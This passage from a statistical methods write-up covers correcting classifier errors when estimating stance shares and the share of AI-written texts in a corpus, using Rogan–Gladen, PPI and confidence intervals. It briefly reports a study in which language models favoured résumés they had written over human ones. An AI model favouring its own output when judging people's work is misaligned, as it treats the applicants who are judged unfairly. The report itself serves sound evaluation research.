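In the running example, this gives (0.3369 − 0.15)/0.70 = 26.7%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and machine-learning researchers call it adjusted counting. Tasche traces the general approach to at least 1966. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

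With three or more labels, the researcher multiplies the observed shares by the inverse of C. The inverse exists only if no row of C is a weighted combination of the others, the condition that Garg and colleagues give for a unique solution. Suppose a classifier never uses the label "neutral". It labels 90% of supporting texts "for" and 90% of opposing texts "against", and splits neutral texts evenly between the two. The neutral row is then the average of the other two. A corpus of only neutral texts would produce the same observed shares as one with equal numbers of supporting and opposing texts, so the researcher could not tell the two apart from those shares.

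With two labels, the correction requires that its denominator, Youden's J, isn't zero. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that assigns labels at random. Dividing by J also magnifies sampling error. A J of 0.70 roughly doubles the variance from the target sample, and a J of 0.1 would multiply it by 100.

Errors in J can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often language models recommend products that aren't in a catalog. For one catalog, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

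### Why the AI share needs a different correction

Correcting all three shares in the first case would divide the top and bottom of the formula by the same 0.70, so the estimated AI share would not change. The correction would not restore the lost precision either.

The formula for α is already a Rogan–Gladen correction, with AI authorship as the condition and the label "neutral" as the test. The test flags 44.4% of AI texts and 32.5% of human texts, so J, the difference between these rates, is 0.119. Estimating an AI share requires texts of known authorship, rather than the texts of known stance needed to correct a stance share.

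A classifier can therefore be useless for measuring stance but adequate for estimating the AI share. In the earlier three-label example, human texts are 45% for, 25% neutral and 30% against, and AI texts are 43%, 42% and 15%. The classifier that never assigns "neutral" labels 56.0% of human texts, 61.2% of AI texts and 56.52% of the target corpus as "for". These figures are not enough to recover the true stance shares, but they give an AI share of (56.52 − 56.0)/(61.2 − 56.0) = 0.52/5.2 = 10%.

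The two purposes also differ if the classifier makes more mistakes on AI text. Suppose AI and human texts are equally neutral, but the classifier wrongly calls 25% of side-taking AI texts neutral, compared with 15% of human ones:

| Neutral share | Human texts | AI texts | Target at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| According to the classifier | 32.5% | 40.0% | 33.25% |
| After correction with the human error rates | 25% | 35.7% | 26.1% |

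Someone studying how AI use affects stance would wrongly conclude that AI texts are 10.7 points more neutral. Estimating the AI share from the uncorrected labels would give the right answer, 0.75/7.5 = 10%, but this estimate would rely entirely on the classifier's mistakes and would be impossible with a better classifier.

Unequal errors can also hide a real difference between AI and human texts. If the classifier correctly labeled only 70% of neutral AI texts and mislabeled 5% of the other AI texts as neutral, it would label 32.3% of AI texts neutral in the running example. That is almost the same as the 32.5% for human texts, so the labels would be useless for estimating α.

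### Do classifiers make different errors on AI text?

Accuracy figures from separate studies don't show an obvious difference between AI-written and human-written text. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark based on politicians' social media posts, checked a language model's stance labels on AI-written replies. The labels were right for 31 of 35 direct replies (89%) and 28 of 35 replies that quoted the post (80%). An unrelated paper about Reddit comments on the Israel–Gaza war, also called *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), reports that a model's labels matched a trained annotator's for 87% of comments. These figures are hard to compare because the topics and labels differ and the samples of AI-written replies are small. With 35 texts, a rate of 80% has a 95% interval of about 64% to 90%.

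Error rates can also differ between labels. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) trained a classifier on models' answers to political questions. The classifier recognized 97% of the answers that disagreed with a statement, but 89% of those that agreed and 89% of the neutral ones.

Comparing original texts with AI-polished versions provides better evidence. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had language models polish texts by people whose political affiliation and other traits they knew. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then tested them on the polished versions. For political affiliation, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.664 to 0.591, compared with 0.490 for guessing. The classifiers also mistook Republicans for Democrats more often. Both versions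 came from the same people, so a study that used predicted affiliation as its label would have found a political difference between the human and AI texts even though the writers' affiliations were the same.

However, affiliation is different from stance, and these classifiers were simpler than current language models. The polishing may also have changed the politics of the texts, in which case some of the classifiers' apparent errors were correct readings of the polished versions. Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, were very similar before and after rewriting. But they might not change much when a small edit reverses a claim, as Claude Haiku's edit to a student's essay on self-driving cars did.

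Tools can overstate the difference between a text and a model's paraphrase of it, or miss a difference. In one example from *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025), a sentiment tool rated a human-written article mostly negative and a model's paraphrase of it slightly positive. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), some of the models used as classifiers tended to give a sentence and its paraphrase by a language model the same sensitivity rating even when human experts saw a change.

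Error rates may also depend on which model wrote the text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well language models could tell whether other models' exam answers were correct. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. If stance classifiers vary this much, an AI reference corpus written by the wrong model would give the wrong error rates as well as the wrong stances.

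Models may also treat their own writing differently. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to human ones, even after controlling for quality. The study of product recommendations found no such effect. Its judge came from the same company as one of the four models it assessed, and the judge's bias was almost the same for that model as for the other three. Checking a title against a catalog depends much less on taste than judging a résumé does, and classifying a stance is probably somewhere in between.

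None of these studies had people label the stances of matched human and AI texts. The best test would have annotators label human drafts and AI rewrites of them without knowing which was which. Comparing their labels with the classifier's would show how often the rewriting changed the stance and how often the classifier mislabeled it.

### The human check in *Stance Drift*

Liu and colleagues made this separation on a small scale and only for AI-written texts. They took 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written on the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each of five assigned stances. Nine people read every argument without AI assistance and chose the stance it expressed, which took each person about four hours. GPT-5.4 also labeled each argument nine times.

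Liu and colleagues counted a generation error when the most common human label differed from the assigned stance, meaning the model had written an argument with the wrong stance. They counted an extraction error when GPT-5.4's most common label differed from the most common human label, meaning GPT-5.4 had mislabeled the argument. The same argument could have both errors.

| Assigned stance | Generation errors (out of 20) | Extraction errors (out of 20) |
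|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |

Generation errors, where a model writes a different stance from the one requested, are counted in the true stance shares of AI texts because they change the text. For example, when GPT-5.4 was asked to agree mildly that people should abandon AI, it argued against the idea all 20 times. Extraction errors, where a text's stance is mislabeled, are counted in the confusion matrix.

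Merging the strong and mild stances would remove all 20 extraction errors on "disagree" and probably most of those on "agree", but the errors on neutral texts would remain. People considered 15 texts neutral. At most five of GPT-5.4's 13 errors can have been on other texts, so it must have misclassified at least eight of those 15, an error rate of over 50%, compared with 15% in the running example.

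The main results of *Stance Drift* imply a neutral share of 17.6% for GPT-5.4, which includes both kinds of error. Comparing it with a hand-coded human share would therefore repeat the mistake of mixing hand-coded and machine-made labels. If GPT-5.4 also mislabels neutral human texts as expressing opinions, using its labels would lower the human neutral share too.

Individual annotators agreed with the most common human label 74.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favors the annotators because their own votes helped determine that label. The check used only one proposition, which was about AI itself, so it can't establish how often GPT-5.4 misreads arguments in general. It also can't show whether the model reads human arguments any better.

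### Hand-labeling part of the corpus

A researcher who suspects that error rates have changed can have people label a random sample of the target corpus. Chen, Lu and colleagues compare ways of combining such a sample with machine labels in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The Rogan–Gladen approach uses the sample to estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the classifier overcounts in the sample and subtracts that from its estimate for the rest of the corpus. If the classifier overcounts neutral texts by 7 percentage points, an estimate of 33.7% becomes 26.7%. A refinement called PPI++ adjusts the weight of the machine labels according to how well they match the human ones.

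The table applies the formulas from Chen and colleagues to 10,000 machine-labeled texts and 500 more that also have hand labels. The last column assumes exact hand-coded reference shares.

| Method | Standard error of the neutral share | Standard error of α |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 hand labels alone | 2.0 points | 11.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.4 points | 14.0 points |
| PPI | 1.8 points | 10.4 points |
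| PPI++ | 1.5 points | 8.9 points |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than an estimate from the hand labels alone, because it uses those labels only to learn the classifier's error rates and ignores the share of them that are neutral. Chen and colleagues prove that PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples.

None of these methods has a standard error close to the 4.0 points that the classifier gives when it labels everything and its error rates stay constant. Even with 2,000 hand labels, PPI++ would have a standard error of 4.7 points. Hand labels are therefore worth collecting mainly to protect against changes in the error rates, because a two-point change can add 11 points to the estimate.

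Reusing one confusion matrix for several kinds of text is risky, although it would save work. In simulations with a poor judge, Fiedler found that correcting two models' scores with one model's error rates could give a worse comparison than no correction. On the biology questions, such a correction gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. For stance, this is a reason not to use error rates from human texts to correct the labels on AI texts.

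Correcting each group separately requires enough labels for each one. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the rates in two experimental conditions separately, with 48 hand-labeled cases for each. The correction reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, while the study's main rater put it at 7.0. The corrected interval included zero, and the study concludes that so few labels can't support a precise result.

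Hand labels can also be wrong. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers. Recent models agreed with attentive people about as often as people agreed with each other, and the models disagreed mostly on texts that also divided people. Clearer instructions increased agreement. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting bounds that allow for the ambiguous texts instead of treating one person's label as the truth. The choice of labeling rule matters less for estimating the AI share, as long as the same rule applies to the reference and target texts.

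### One interval for all the sources of error

When the classifier labels everything, the interval for α must cover sampling error in three sets of texts. Write p, q and r for the machine-labeled neutral shares, and n, h and a for the numbers of target, human reference and AI reference texts. The large-sample formula from Vaz and colleagues becomes

variance of α = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − α)²p(1 − p)/h + α²q(1 − q)/a]/(q − p)².

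With 10,000 target texts, 5,000 human reference texts and 1,000 AI reference texts, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from about −3% to 23%. The target corpus contributes 37% of the variance, the human reference 59% and the AI reference 4%. Counting only the target's sampling error would narrow the interval to about 2% to 18% and wrongly rule out zero.

If human and AI texts cost the same to collect, about nine in ten reference texts should be human, because human texts make up most of the corpus. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the same principle to divide hand labels between categories in the way that makes the interval shortest.

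The formula has no term for the confusion matrix, because the machine-labeled references already include the classifier's errors. If the references are hand-coded, the matrix adds a further source of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include it by simulation. That study used a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of the same paper, and had measured its sensitivity on 70 pairs of comments and its specificity on 94. In each of 10,000 rounds, it resampled the papers, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The middle 95% of the results gave the interval. For an AI share, each round would have four steps:

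1. Resample the target texts, keeping together texts by the same author or from the same discussion.
2. Resample the human and AI reference texts.
3. Resample the hand-labeled texts and recalculate the confusion matrix.
4. Correct the target's label shares and calculate α, without cutting off values below 0% or above 100%.

If the hand-labeled sample contains no errors of a particular kind, resampling it in step 3 would give an error rate of zero every time, as if the classifier could never make that mistake. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* avoids this by drawing the rates from a beta distribution, so the rate for that error is always above zero.

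Resampling can't account for a change in error rates that the hand-labeled texts don't reflect. The researcher has to choose a plausible range for that change and widen the interval accordingly. In the running example, the estimate moves by 5.7 points for each percentage point of change in how often the classifier labels side-taking human texts neutral. Allowing for a change of one point in either direction would widen the interval, which was −3% to 23%, to about −8% to 28%.
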